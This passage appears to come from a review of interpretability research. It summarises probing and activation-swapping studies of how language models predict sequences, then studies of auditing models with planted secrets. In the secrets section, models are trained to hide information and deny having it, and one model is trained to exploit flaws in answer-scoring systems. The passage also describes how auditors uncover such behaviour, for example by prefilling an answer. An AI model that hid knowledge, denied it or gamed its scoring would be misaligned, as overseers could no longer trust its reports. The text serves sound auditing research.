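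Dai and colleagues gave 12 language models sequences from 75 such processes, with no further training. The models' predictions generally approached the best possible ones as the sequences got longer. No known method matched the models' behaviour everywhere, so three types of method remained candidates. Dai and colleagues group two of them as soft n-grams, which predict from the last few symbols using weights learned from the sequence so far. The third type, spectral methods, estimates statistics for pairs and triples of symbols and uses them to update a belief about the state.

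They showed mathematically that a transformer could implement any of these methods, so that did not settle which one the model used either. They then examined Qwen-3-1.7B, a 28-layer model. They reduced each layer's activations to their main directions of variation and fitted linear probes for the quantities each method would compute. Then they swapped parts of the activations between sequences and checked whether the prediction changed as each method implied.

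The bigram, which predicts the next symbol from the current one alone, shows why both probing and swapping were needed. Probes could read the bigram prediction in every case. Swapping that prediction steered the output almost as well as swapping the ideal belief in processes where the latest symbol nearly identifies the state, but had essentially no effect where evidence has to build up over many steps. The soft n-gram was the most effective candidate across both kinds of process.

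Dai and colleagues conclude that the models use an approximation based on a limited window of recent symbols, even where tracking the whole history would do better. This was the best of the candidates they tried, but an untested one could be better. When older symbols matter little, a good window of recent symbols also gives nearly the same prediction as the ideal belief, so the two are hard to tell apart.

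In the slow-changing processes, probes could read the ideal belief in the first three layers, but swaps there had no effect, even when they replaced the whole residual stream at that position. Dai and colleagues take this as evidence that a feature can be decodable without being used. That holds for the belief at that one position. But the swaps left all the earlier positions unchanged, and attention in later layers could collect the original symbols from them again, so the model may still need the same information.

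Another model, OLMo-2-1B, had a readable belief at many layers, but swapping the whole activation never produced the expected prediction. Its poor performance on the task may explain this. Replacing the whole activation in the last layer gives the model's own prediction for the other sequence, and if that prediction is poor, no swap can make it match the ideal one. The model seems to contain the information needed for a good prediction but no rule for turning it into one.

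### Planted secrets

For most tasks that language models do, no one knows the right internal rule, but researchers can train a model to hold a secret they already know and test whether it can be found. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to act on a piece of information but deny having it. One model gave hints about a secret word without saying it, as in the test for activation oracles, and another adapted its replies to the user's sex while claiming not to know it. A second language model, acting as an auditor, then tried to guess the secret using various methods.

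Some of the methods use only text. In a prefill, for example, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret word is", and lets the model continue. Other methods read activations. The logit lens applies the model's output weights to a middle layer's activation to score words, then lists the highest-scoring ones. Sparse autoencoders list active features instead.

Many methods of both kinds improved on simple questioning, but prefilling was the most effective overall. Training had taught the models to deny the secret when asked, and prefilling probably worked so well because it skips the point where the denial would normally start. Reading activations was often unnecessary for these models, but it might still reveal the secret of a model trained to resist prefills.

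In an earlier experiment, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit known flaws in the systems that score language models' answers. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only talk to it did not. Sparse autoencoders helped, but so did searching the training data, so we can't attribute the three teams' success to reading activations alone.

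The clearest success for activations came from comparing a model before and after extra training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) took the average difference between the two versions' activations on the first few tokens of unrelated text. Adding this difference to the model's activations made the model produce text similar to its extra training data. An auditor with access to this method did much better than one that could only question the model.

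This method requires the original model, which an outside auditor may not have. The result may also apply more to planted secrets than to knowledge that models acquire in ordinary training. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting to a narrow set of examples. When they mixed ordinary text into the extra training, the traces largely disappeared.
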